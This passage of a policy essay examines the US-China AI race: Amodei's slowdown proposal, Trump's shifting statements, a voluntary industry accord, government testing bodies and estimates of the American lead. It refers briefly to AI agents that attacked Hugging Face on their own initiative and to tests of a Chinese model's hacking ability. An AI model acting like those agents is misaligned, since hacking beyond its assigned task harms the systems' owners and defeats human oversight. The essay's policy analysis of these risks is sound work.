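Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons. He agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. He also argues that the Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if nothing went wrong, they could give China military dominance over democracies, for example through AI-driven drones. The phrase "carefully preventing" fits badly with an essay prompted by what had happened at OpenAI and Anthropic.

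If the lead is six to seven months, as ChinaTalk estimates, Amodei's rule allows a slowdown of about that length. The rule would allow no longer a slowdown if the agents in July had shut down a hospital, because the limit depends on the lead and not on the danger. Evidence of danger can persuade someone who follows this rule to use the lead for safety, but not to slow down for longer than the lead. Trump's reply that he wants to keep the lead is even more restrictive, because keeping all of it rules out any slowdown that would shorten it.

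Two things could loosen the limit. First, ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would probably lose only part of its lead if it slowed down, because Chinese developers learn from American ones. Second, Amodei wants to lengthen the lead by restricting sales of chips and chipmaking machines, stopping smuggling, and protecting American models from theft, which he thinks could widen the gap over three to five years. Much of the gain would therefore come after the six to twelve months in which he expects the danger to become severe.

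Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A country can lead in benchmark scores and trail in robots, factories or electricity. The important questions are whether one side has a specific advantage, such as cyberattacks that the other cannot detect or repair, and whether that advantage lasts. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead might prompt China to act, for instance against Taiwan, before it lost the chance. These objections are stronger against a general fear of falling behind than against Amodei's specific example of drones, although he would still have to show how a better model leads to more and better drones.

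### Endorsements and suspicion

Within days, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed agreement. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, and Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right", but neither endorsed the full plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down. Anthropic did not promise to slow down alone either.

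David Sacks criticized the companies for this gap on 13 September, writing, "Stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He said he would support a developer that found its unreleased models frightening and chose to slow down. He added that the companies' motives were not purely altruistic, because a damaging cyberattack by their products could cost them a fortune in court, according to The Straits Times.

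Sacks is right that a company may slow down without anyone's permission. But a company that does so alone loses customers to rivals that don't, which is why Amodei wanted the government to make coordination legal. Sacks's reply also weakens the race argument. If it would be responsible for the leading American developers to slow down by choice, then losing some of the lead to China must sometimes be acceptable, and a law requiring the slowdown would hardly make the same loss unacceptable.

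Some critics on the other side shared Sacks's suspicion of Amodei. Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had been boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf welcomes Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but rejects the idea that the industry should police itself. Both men doubt that Amodei can judge his own case fairly, but Sacks concludes that the government should leave the companies alone, and Karpf that it should not. Neither objection bears on what the 1,200 agents did, because METR's account does not depend on Amodei's motives.

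Chinese state media responded to the condition about China by accusing Amodei of following a "cold war playbook", according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in the same article that Beijing has become reluctant to discuss either safety or export controls because Americans keep linking them. The part of the plan meant to reassure Washington therefore makes the plan's last step harder.

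### Trump's answers

Trump responded to the call for a slowdown repeatedly over the next two months. The table gives his main statements in order.

| Date | Occasion | On the danger | On the race | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Reporters in Ireland | "Things that won't happen" | "Whoever wins with AI wins" | Denying and discrediting, with the race argument added |
| 14 September | Telephone call to the All-In Summit | "The whole thing is a hoax" | Critics may be helping China | Denying and discrediting |
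| 26–29 September | Remarks after Xi's visit and at the signing of the accord | Not addressed | No "brakes"; never "stifle" AI | None; he rejects limits without discussing the evidence |
| 8 November | CBS interview | Manageable | No rules that leave America in "a deep second position" | Outweighing |
| 19 November | Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen | "Some bad elements" | No "globalist regulation" | Outweighing |

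In Ireland, Trump first said that the government could "put guardrails" on AI, then blamed "negative forces" for bringing up dangers that he said would never occur. He did not identify these forces, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*. The chief executive of a leading American AI company had raised the subject a day earlier. Trump's reasons also conflict. If the dangers will not occur, there is nothing for the race with China to outweigh. But he also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks, which concedes that there are some.

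The next day Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage in Los Angeles and who also considers the risks overblown. Trump told the audience over speakerphone that AI would not take over the world. That forecast may be right, but he called "the whole thing" a hoax when OpenAI and METR had already published reports on the attack on Hugging Face.

Financial Express reports that in the same call he said critics of AI were "playing right into the hands" of people who wanted it to fail, who might be "political people" or China. The race argument had used China as a reason to accept a danger, but he was now using it as a reason to distrust whoever reported one. An official can make this charge against any warning, even one from somebody like Amodei who wants to keep China behind.

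Trump also asked on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to cast doubt on their judgment, but if the rules could do that, their call deserves more trust, because people seldom exaggerate a danger when doing so could ruin their own companies. His claim also conflicts with the view of Sacks, who thought that Amodei wanted rules to protect Anthropic from newer rivals. The same rules are unlikely to both bankrupt Anthropic and protect it. In another post Trump wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". But even a very intelligent president depends on what his testers find and on whether he believes them.

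At the end of September, Trump stopped arguing about the danger and spoke only about policy. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

His tone had changed by the CBS interview, broadcast on 8 November, a few days after Democrats won the midterm elections. The interviewer asked whether America should accept the risks of AI to beat China. Trump replied that the risks were manageable, that he did not "mind guardrails", and that he was ready to work with Democrats on them. He ruled out only regulation that would leave the country far behind. He said, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it."

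Trump's argument is that the lead over China outweighs the danger, so his critics can respond by trying to show that a particular rule would give up little of the lead. He did not say how great a danger would justify giving up part of it, so a worse incident would not necessarily change his answer. He also wrongly claimed that China has "no guardrails"; it has regulated public chatbots since 2023.

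On 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but that "we have to be very careful" with the rest. He then promised to oppose any attempt "to control and stifle SI" (super intelligence, his preferred name for AI), according to Hürriyet Daily News.

In eight weeks, Trump went from calling the danger a hoax to describing it as a manageable problem. His policy changed much less. In Ireland he had already mentioned guardrails, and in November he still rejected foreign control and any domestic rule that would lose the US its lead. It is unclear why his description changed. He mentions no incident or test in the published quotations from November, and he had political reasons to soften, since an AP-NORC poll in September had found most Americans worried about the pace of AI. The commentator Bill O'Reilly suggested on 1 December that Trump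 fears China will "weaponize" AI and dominate the world, but IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) points out that this is a friendly observer's impression, not a statement by Trump.

### The accord of 29 September

Trump's administration acted on the danger sooner than his words suggest. On 29 September, fifteen days after the telephone call to Huang, he signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to work with "independent auditors" who would check whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, and to try to keep their tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways" (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

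Those promises cover the kind of incident that happened in July, which neither Lutnick's 2025 list nor the June 2026 executive order had addressed. An accord about AI that hacks on its own initiative implies that the danger is real, despite what the president had called it two weeks earlier.

The enforcement is weak. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", and it has no legal force. iDNES.cz (2026) lists the companies' commitments:

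- to set up strong internal controls that track what their AI can do, with teams to run them
- to work with outside auditors
- to create an independent committee that oversees the internal teams and judges whether the companies are keeping the accord

The companies have promised to create the teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and they want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027. They will therefore help set up the body that judges them. Neither account of the accord mentions a duty to publish what the auditors find. An auditor who finds a serious fault might tell the company, the committee and perhaps the government, but not the company's customers.

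The best argument for the accord is that the companies could begin at once, while Congress had passed no law on frontier models. The dates also let outsiders check whether each company has hired auditors by the new year.

On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications wherever the law allows, IBTimes UK reports.

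### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI and ensure that America "continues to lead the World". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Hindustan Times names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). None of these six comes from the Commerce Department, where the government's own AI testers work.

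The Force first met in mid-October and adopted a charter. It has 120 days to recommend what part the federal government should play in regulating AI, so its recommendations are due in the first half of February 2027. Clayton said afterward that the meeting had set out how to make sure companies carry out the accord, according to the conservative outlet RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If companies comply, officials will learn earlier of the next incident like the one at Hugging Face, but the public may not, since the reports go to a body run by the head of the intelligence agencies.

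At the same meeting the Force asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a study of the risks. The study is to cover hacking and essential services, biological dangers and tools with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability". The last area returns loss of control to the government's agenda after sixteen months in which Lutnick's list left it out, though so far the government has only requested a study. Sacks, who co-chairs the council, is entitled to his view of Anthropic's motives, but a report on whether developers can control their models would carry more weight from someone who had not already accused one of them of fear-mongering.

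Officials from the administration met company representatives again in early December to discuss the next steps under the accord.

### The testing center without a director

The government already had an office that knew how to test models, the former CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI. On 8 November the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, said that the office's second director of the year had resigned after a few months and that the head of its parent institute was filling in. Other staff had also left, and on $10 million a year the center could hardly compete for staff with the companies it tests.

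Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current employees, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen. The president would be better informed if he heard from the testers directly, but if they also stopped publishing, nobody else could tell whether he had listened to them. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center and pointed instead to the Force and its study of risks.

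In a Spanish version of the report in El Comercio, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argues that putting Clayton and Michael in charge frames model safety as a matter of national security, which calls for discretion and secrecy, and that this overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Securitization theory describes this mechanism, but here the same framing also brought the danger more official attention than it had received in 2025.

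Testing agents is also technically harder than testing chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to do it. If an agent's task is to book a flight, older tests check only whether the booking was correct. An agent could pass after making a serious mistake along the way, so testers need to examine every step. For example, most of what METR learned about why the agents attacked Hugging Face came from their messages and reasoning. A government that relied on companies' summaries would miss this evidence, and the center had neither the leadership nor the money to do much of the testing alone.

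### Talks with China

Trump's dealings with Xi Jinping cast doubt on another premise of the race argument, that China will carry on whatever the United States does. After Xi's state visit in September, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). iDNES.cz reported that the two leaders agreed AI safety measures are necessary.

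The governments planned to hold their next exchange no later than November, but it is unclear whether they did. Trump was in Shenzhen that month for the Asia-Pacific summit and had expected to meet Xi there. The account of his speech in Hürriyet Daily News mentions several AI dangers that concern both countries, including bioweapons and out-of-control agents, but no session of the dialogue. Amodei praised the incident channel in the sequel to his essay but did not mention any meeting.

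An incident channel would not slow either side down, so a believer in the race argument can support it. It might also help Washington learn that a break-in at an American hospital by Chinese agents was an accident. But it does not restrain development, and Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" suggests that he does not want it to. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, hoped for more. He expected Chinese developers who saw the same problems to reach the same conclusion and agree to slow down together. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman tried another approach and reminded Trump that he could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

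### The November sequel and Congress

In September, Amodei had asked mainly for coordination. In November, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law. It would require developers to assess the risks of their models, let auditors test the models and admit outside evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and pace the development of the most capable models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun to follow parts of this framework voluntarily.

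Amodei's view of China changed less. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first, but he gave more weight to safety when he discussed the American lead. According to the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he answered the objection about China by arguing that Washington has other ways to hold it back and that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He backed three chip bills that supporters hoped to attach to the annual defense bill. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Trump has given no such condition, but Amodei did not say what evidence would convince him.

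thezvi thinks that the lead would allow a larger slowdown than Amodei proposes, and asks him to say whether he would support a pause if every country joined. He also reports that the promise of outside evaluators has partly failed in practice. Companies have let evaluators in, but without the full access of an employee, because they have trade secrets to protect. The Associated Press likewise found that companies can limit evaluators' access and ignore their conclusions. That weakens the only step of the September plan that Anthropic could take by itself, and it is the best argument for putting evaluators into law.

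Congress had done little by the time the sequel appeared. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted everyone in "one big meeting", and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called for "decisive action" to slow development. Neither proposed concrete measures. The Straits Times reported ideas ranging from a law on biological and nuclear risks to a ban on superintelligence, but none had a clear path to a vote before the elections.

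Republicans also still wanted a federal law that would override state laws. thezvi observes that the newer versions at least offer some federal rules in return, unlike the clause that the Senate removed in 2025. Amodei opposes a broad override and argues that federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed. He also wants developers to remain liable for harm they negligently cause, even when they have complied with the law. The dispute over state laws could defeat a bill whose safety rules both parties accept, because a company that wants one national standard gains little from a federal minimum.

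The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. O'Reilly said he would be surprised if Trump vetoed a bill to regulate AI, but by early December the president had not said which measures he would sign.

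## How far ahead the United States is and what China does about AI risk

By November 2026 Trump was willing to accept guardrails on AI as long as they did not make the United States lose its lead. To judge a particular rule by that test, he would need to know how long the lead is and how much the rule would shorten it. American officials have measured the length of the lead more carefully than you would guess from most speeches about the race.

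### CAISI's measurements

The most detailed official estimate comes from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office. On 1 May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the best American models.

CAISI estimated the ability of AI models and the difficulty of test tasks with item response theory, a method from school testing that infers both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), so it succeeds half the time on a task that matches its ability. CAISI fitted this formula to 35 models and 16 sets of tasks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, with each field counted equally. It then drew a trend line through the best public models of each country and measured how far one line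 trailed the other.

DeepSeek's model scored 800, about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. OpenAI's newest model at the time, GPT-5.5, scored 1260. Each 200-point increase roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

In DeepSeek's own tests, its model had matched American models only two months old. Both comparisons can be accurate, because they used different tasks. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and it kept two of them from developers, who could not have trained their models on the answers. DeepSeek's model did badly on those two, scoring 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% at rewriting programs in another programming language, and 46% against 79% at abstract reasoning. On three mathematics contests it scored 96% or 97%, slightly ahead of Anthropic's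 Opus 4.6.

The eight-month figure is therefore an average across fields where the gap ranges from almost nothing to very wide, and different weights would give a different number. CAISI also belongs to a department that promotes American AI, which is a reason to look closely at its choices. But it published its scores and method, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly.

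An earlier CAISI evaluation found the same pattern in Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. The model scored 93% on one mathematics contest, compared with 92% for GPT-5, but it solved 40% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 74% for GPT-5.

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which topped a coding leaderboard within hours. CAISI and the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested its hacking ability, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results. In one test, the models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. The leading American models averaged 76% and Kimi K3 averaged 32%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

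The other test was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and the leading American models 28.5, but Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once somebody had told it to and given it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real company might be harder to attack.

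The American standards agency published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on its website on 23 July, six weeks after the Wall Street Journal reported the order to stop publishing. The halt therefore had at least one exception, a test of a Chinese model. Senator Budd had said that this kind of report would make American companies more competitive.

### Why the estimates differ

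Other estimates of the gap run from three to seven months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that UK AISI found two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched closed models (those that companies keep on their own servers) released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. NDTV says the comparison covers general performance, but The Decoder cites it in a discussion of hacking, so it is safest to read it as an estimate of the gap in cyber skills.

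The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 4.4 months behind the best closed American models, according to a Mozilla report cited in Mint's *America versus China*. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. It also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023.

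| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Best public Chinese and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, by country | Best Chinese and American models on a general index | About 7 months on average since 2023 |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and the closed frontier, probably on cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Best open-weight models from any country and the best closed American ones | 4.4 months |
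| Epoch AI, open-weight models | Best open-weight models from any country and the frontier | About 3 months on average |

These people were measuring different things. The open-weight lag indicates how soon a criminal or a small government can get an ability that only a few companies had before. It is a weaker measure of China's progress, since American companies also publish open-weight models, and a good one from Meta would shorten this lag without helping Beijing. The Chinese lag compares the two countries' models, whether or not they are published. If DeepSeek stopped publishing its best models, the open-weight lag could grow while the Chinese lag stayed the same. The cyber lag covers a single skill and matters most to someone defending a network, such as a hospital's. It could be long even when Chinese models had nearly caught up in mathematics.

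These estimates cover only models that people outside the company could test. Anthropic did not sell Mythos Preview to the public, and American companies often use new models internally before release, so their real lead may be longer than these estimates suggest. Chinese companies may also hold models back, though they have had less reason to while trying to win customers.

Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In the same article, Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at Johns Hopkins University, calls the gap "narrow and fragile." A president who heard about the race only when a Chinese company released something impressive would think the American lead was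 much shorter than it usually is.

### What a pause would use up

Amodei would let American companies slow down by as much as they lead Chinese ones, so how much slowing he would allow depends on how the lead is measured. If u and c are the speeds of American and Chinese progress during a slowdown, each as a share of its normal speed, and the two normal speeds are about equal, then a slowdown of P months uses up P × (c − u) months of lead.

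- A complete American pause of six months, with China continuing at full speed, uses up 6 × (1 − 0) = 6 months.
- A year at half speed also uses up 6 months, 12 × (1 − 0.5).
- If China slows to half speed while the United States pauses for six months, the pause uses up 3 months.

On CAISI's estimate, the United States would still be two months ahead after a six-month pause, even if China did not slow down. On Mozilla's estimate it would be more than a month behind, but that figure includes open-weight models from every country, so it is the wrong one for comparing the United States with China. On the British range it would be somewhere between two months behind and one month ahead, though that range may apply only to hacking.

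On the best evidence available, an official who wants to keep some of the US lead could therefore defend a slowdown of a few months, but not a two-year pause without China's agreement. Most of the safety measures that Congress and the states have considered are far milder than either.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Even a long lead would be little comfort if China were putting everything it had into building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and Americans often assume it is. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Chinese AI*, the host describes conversations about AI policy at a conference in Berkeley, some of them with technical staff from leading developers. Many of them started from the assumption that China would never slow down, or that it did not care about safety. On another podcast, CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*,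 Graylin, who used to run the phone maker HTC's business in China, called the belief that China would keep going and win if America slowed "complete BS".

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who with Stephen Cave had warned about talk of an AI race in 2018, made the more careful case in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote this passage, add that some of these people probably believe the story and that others may be inflating the threat on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they lobby and gain from policies that favor speed.

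They also do not see the secrecy and strict technology controls that marked the nuclear race, and they find little public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. Chinese policy fits this reading. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which is mostly about getting AI into factories, hospitals, schools and offices. Chinese developers have also been releasing their best models for anyone to download, which a government would be unlikely to allow if it expected whoever reached superintelligence first to rule the world.

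But some Chinese companies say they want superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba and Meta among the established firms that aim for it. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that artificial general intelligence had become the company's main objective, and that September he described it as a step toward superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder has also named general intelligence as his goal. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

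This evidence counts against the claim that only Americans care about superintelligence. It is weaker evidence of a national race, because a company's ambitions are not a government's program, and American executives said the same things for years before Washington took much notice. The open publication of models does not settle the matter either, because a company that is behind can sensibly give models away to win users, and it might stop once it got ahead.

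Defenders of the race argument can also point out that governments hide their most important weapons programs. American intelligence underestimated the size of the secret Soviet germ-weapons program, and the Chinese army would not publicize an AI project of its own. But such a project would need a great many advanced chips, and China does not have enough of them. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, puts China's computing power at about a tenth of America's.

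Ó hÉigeartaigh's view is probably right about the Chinese government up to 2025, but it is less certain to hold for what the government does next. Rendall and colleagues worry that China will feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. The race argument can hold even if China is not racing, because a China that is only following could still overtake the United States if the United States stopped.

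### China's rules on AI

China began regulating AI before the United States or the European Union did, and its rules are legally binding on companies. The commentator Scott Jennings was wrong to write in September 2026 that China was speeding ahead "with zero regulation", according to Townhall's *Scott Jennings Calls the AI Panic Will Give China the Advantage* (2026). Trump's November claim that China has "no guardrails" is equally wrong.

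| Chinese rule | In force from | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register influential algorithms with the government and let users turn off personalized recommendations |
| "Deep synthesis" (deepfakes) | January 2023 | Label generated images, sound and video, and verify who their users are |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register before launching a chatbot that could influence public opinion |
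| Labels for AI content | September 2025 | Put visible labels and hidden markers on generated content |

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes how Beijing arrived at its early AI rules. Sheehan told the Center for Humane Technology that he takes a regulation apart and traces each idea to its source, which may be a university scholar who popularized a concept. The deepfake rule, for example, came out of a long discussion in China about how to handle fake videos. If he is right, Chinese rules come out of arguments among experts and officials, much as rules do elsewhere, and people whose views are rejected in one argument may prevail in a later one.

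Jennings could answer that these rules address other concerns. Much of what Chinese regulators check is whether a chatbot contradicts the Communist Party. The rules on generative AI require content to reflect "core socialist values", and the standard for the security assessment requires companies to test their models with banks of questions the models should refuse. The same standard covers discrimination, privacy and commercial violations. The generative AI rules do not apply to a company that builds a model for research or its own use without offering it to the Chinese public. A developer could therefore train a model able to design a virus or escape its servers without breaking any of these rules, as long as it kept the model in-house.

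That objection to Beijing's rules is fair, but it also applies to Washington. No federal law requires American developers to test their models for dangerous abilities. They test by choice, under voluntary agreements with the government, or because of state laws that Trump's task force was set up to challenge.

On 26 July 2025, three days after Trump's AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai and proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. The non-binding plan asks governments to assess risks, share information about threats and build testing systems, and it gives the United Nations the central role. In September 2025, Chinese standards experts working under the internet regulator published a revised safety framework that went further on the dangers that worry people like Bengio, listing loss of human control and the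 spread of knowledge about biological and nuclear weapons among the risks of AI. The framework is also voluntary.

Chinese leaders have continued to make such appeals. Xi Jinping called for strong regulation and oversight of AI at the 2026 conference in Shanghai, and on 23 September his ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for "a consensus-based global governance framework". Both appeals appear in Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), an article by an international relations scholar from the academic news site The Conversation. China gives up little by making these speeches. It would gain influence from a global AI body made up mostly of developing countries that buy its technology, and calling for restraint is easy for the country that is behind. The speeches still make it harder to claim that China would reject any agreement,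 because nobody has tested its offer.

### What Chinese laboratories publish

The best Chinese work on catastrophic AI risk comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing frontier risks. The framework sets "red lines" that no developer should cross and "yellow lines" that should trigger stronger safeguards, in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models against these lines. It reported that none had crossed a red line but several had crossed a yellow line, particularly in their ability to persuade people.

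The companies that build China's most capable models have published much less. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments in December 2024 and promised to test their models for dangers. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had signed the international commitments made at the Seoul summit that May, which required each company to publish a policy on severe risks before the Paris summit. By the end of 2025, neither Z.ai nor any other leading Chinese company had published a policy like those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which state the test results that would make the company stop or add safeguards. In December 2025, graders for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, gave DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba grades around D, and gave Meta and xAI similar grades.

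A company that publishes no safety tests may still run them. DeepSeek described some safety tests when it published its R1 research in Nature in 2025, and Chinese companies share information with regulators that they don't share with the public. The models' behavior is better evidence than the absence of published tests. Kimi K3 helped testers develop software attacks and carry out hacking operations without objecting, and its safeguards did not stop it. Eighteen months earlier, R1 had refused none of fifty harmful requests. The British and American testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models to see their full abilities, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's weights are public, so anyone could remove any safeguards Moonshot added later.

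Instead of "no guardrails", defenders of the race argument could therefore make the better claim that Chinese companies build powerful models with weak protection against misuse and publish little about the worst dangers. That claim supports defending American networks and keeping the lead, but not copying the Chinese companies.

### Whether safety rules cost the lead

China's experience also casts some doubt on the premise that safety measures slow companies down. Chinese companies had to register their public chatbots with the government before launch, which is close to the licensing that Altman told Cruz's committee would be disastrous. During the same years, they narrowed the gap with American companies that faced no similar requirement. The comparison is imperfect because the rules don't cover internal research and catching up is easier than leading. But it is hard to believe that a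 duty to test and report would cripple American companies when a stricter duty did not stop Chinese companies from gaining on them.

How much a safety rule slows AI developers depends on the rule. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that the free world should get advanced AI first, but argues that safety rules affect the race so little that "even the sign is uncertain". A law that made a developer spend 2% of its staff and computing power on safety tests would delay it by about a week over a year, a small part of a US lead of seven or eight months. Such a law could lengthen the lead if it also made companies protect their models from theft.

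Abiri reaches a similar conclusion in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He asks whether giving up oversight would bring the benefits the race argument promises, including a lasting lead and faster innovation.

He reports that the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The figures come from Stanford University's AI Index and refer to scores on a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers, so they cannot be converted into months. He concludes that nobody should trade permanent safety for an advantage that disappears so quickly. NDTV reports that David Sacks looked at the same trend after Kimi K3 and argued that the United States could not afford to slow down with excessive regulation. Both reactions make sense, because losing a few weeks of a four-month lead matters little if the lead will always be short and temporary, but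 could matter a great deal if there is a moment when being ahead decides everything.

On innovation, Abiri says companies find clear rules easier to work with than uncertain liability, and that investment goes to regulated markets. Much of the research he cites is about environmental law. One well-known paper argued that good environmental rules can prompt inventions that partly or fully repay their cost, and a later review found that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. His claim that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD" goes too far, although Tesla did earn a good deal of money by selling emission credits to other carmakers. Car companies compete over decades, so a study of their profits cannot show what a three-month delay does to an AI developer whose rivals are four months behind. Abiri is more convincing when he argues that not every rule is a burden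 than when he discusses particular rules for frontier models.

The article in Business Standard makes a bolder claim, that slowing American AI would also slow Chinese AI. It argues that China has too little computing power to match American companies on its own, so its developers rely on distilling American models. On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of doing this aggressively. The scholar borrows Sheehan's comparison of the two countries to a speedboat and the water skier it pulls, who slows down when the boat does.

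The image fits the evidence fairly well and is a strong answer to anyone who thinks racing faster will widen the gap. But it has limits that its author does not discuss. When a boat slows, the skier first glides closer, so a slowdown would still shorten the lead for a while. In the formula above, c would fall but stay larger than u. American companies can also make copying harder without slowing down, by keeping their best models private for longer or catching the accounts that copy them. Chinese companies also make some progress on their own. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI before he joined OpenAI, called Kimi K3 a genuinely capable model, and NDTV reports that others saw it as proof that Chinese companies no longer just copy.

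The claim that China would slow down somewhat is therefore easier to defend than the claim that it would slow down equally. If the weaker claim is true, the first calculation in the list above, which assumes China continues at full speed, is the worst case.

### Whether winning brings security

The argument that losing the race would be worse than the danger from AI assumes that winning would make the United States safe. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence. The United States might lose, since only one country can win. The race might start a war, because a government that expects its rival to gain an overwhelming advantage has a reason to strike while it still can. Or both countries might lose control of what they build.

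Their argument about war rests partly on how hard AI is to measure. Intelligence can't be counted the way spies counted Soviet missiles, and the tests are imprecise, so two governments might each conclude that they were ahead and would win a confrontation. As a mild example, DeepSeek's figures for its V4 Pro model put China two months behind, while the American government's put it eight months behind. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, is less worried about a disarming attack, because he expects that a nuclear power could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. If he is right, an American lead would be worth less than supporters of the dominance doctrine suppose, and a Chinese lead would be less frightening.

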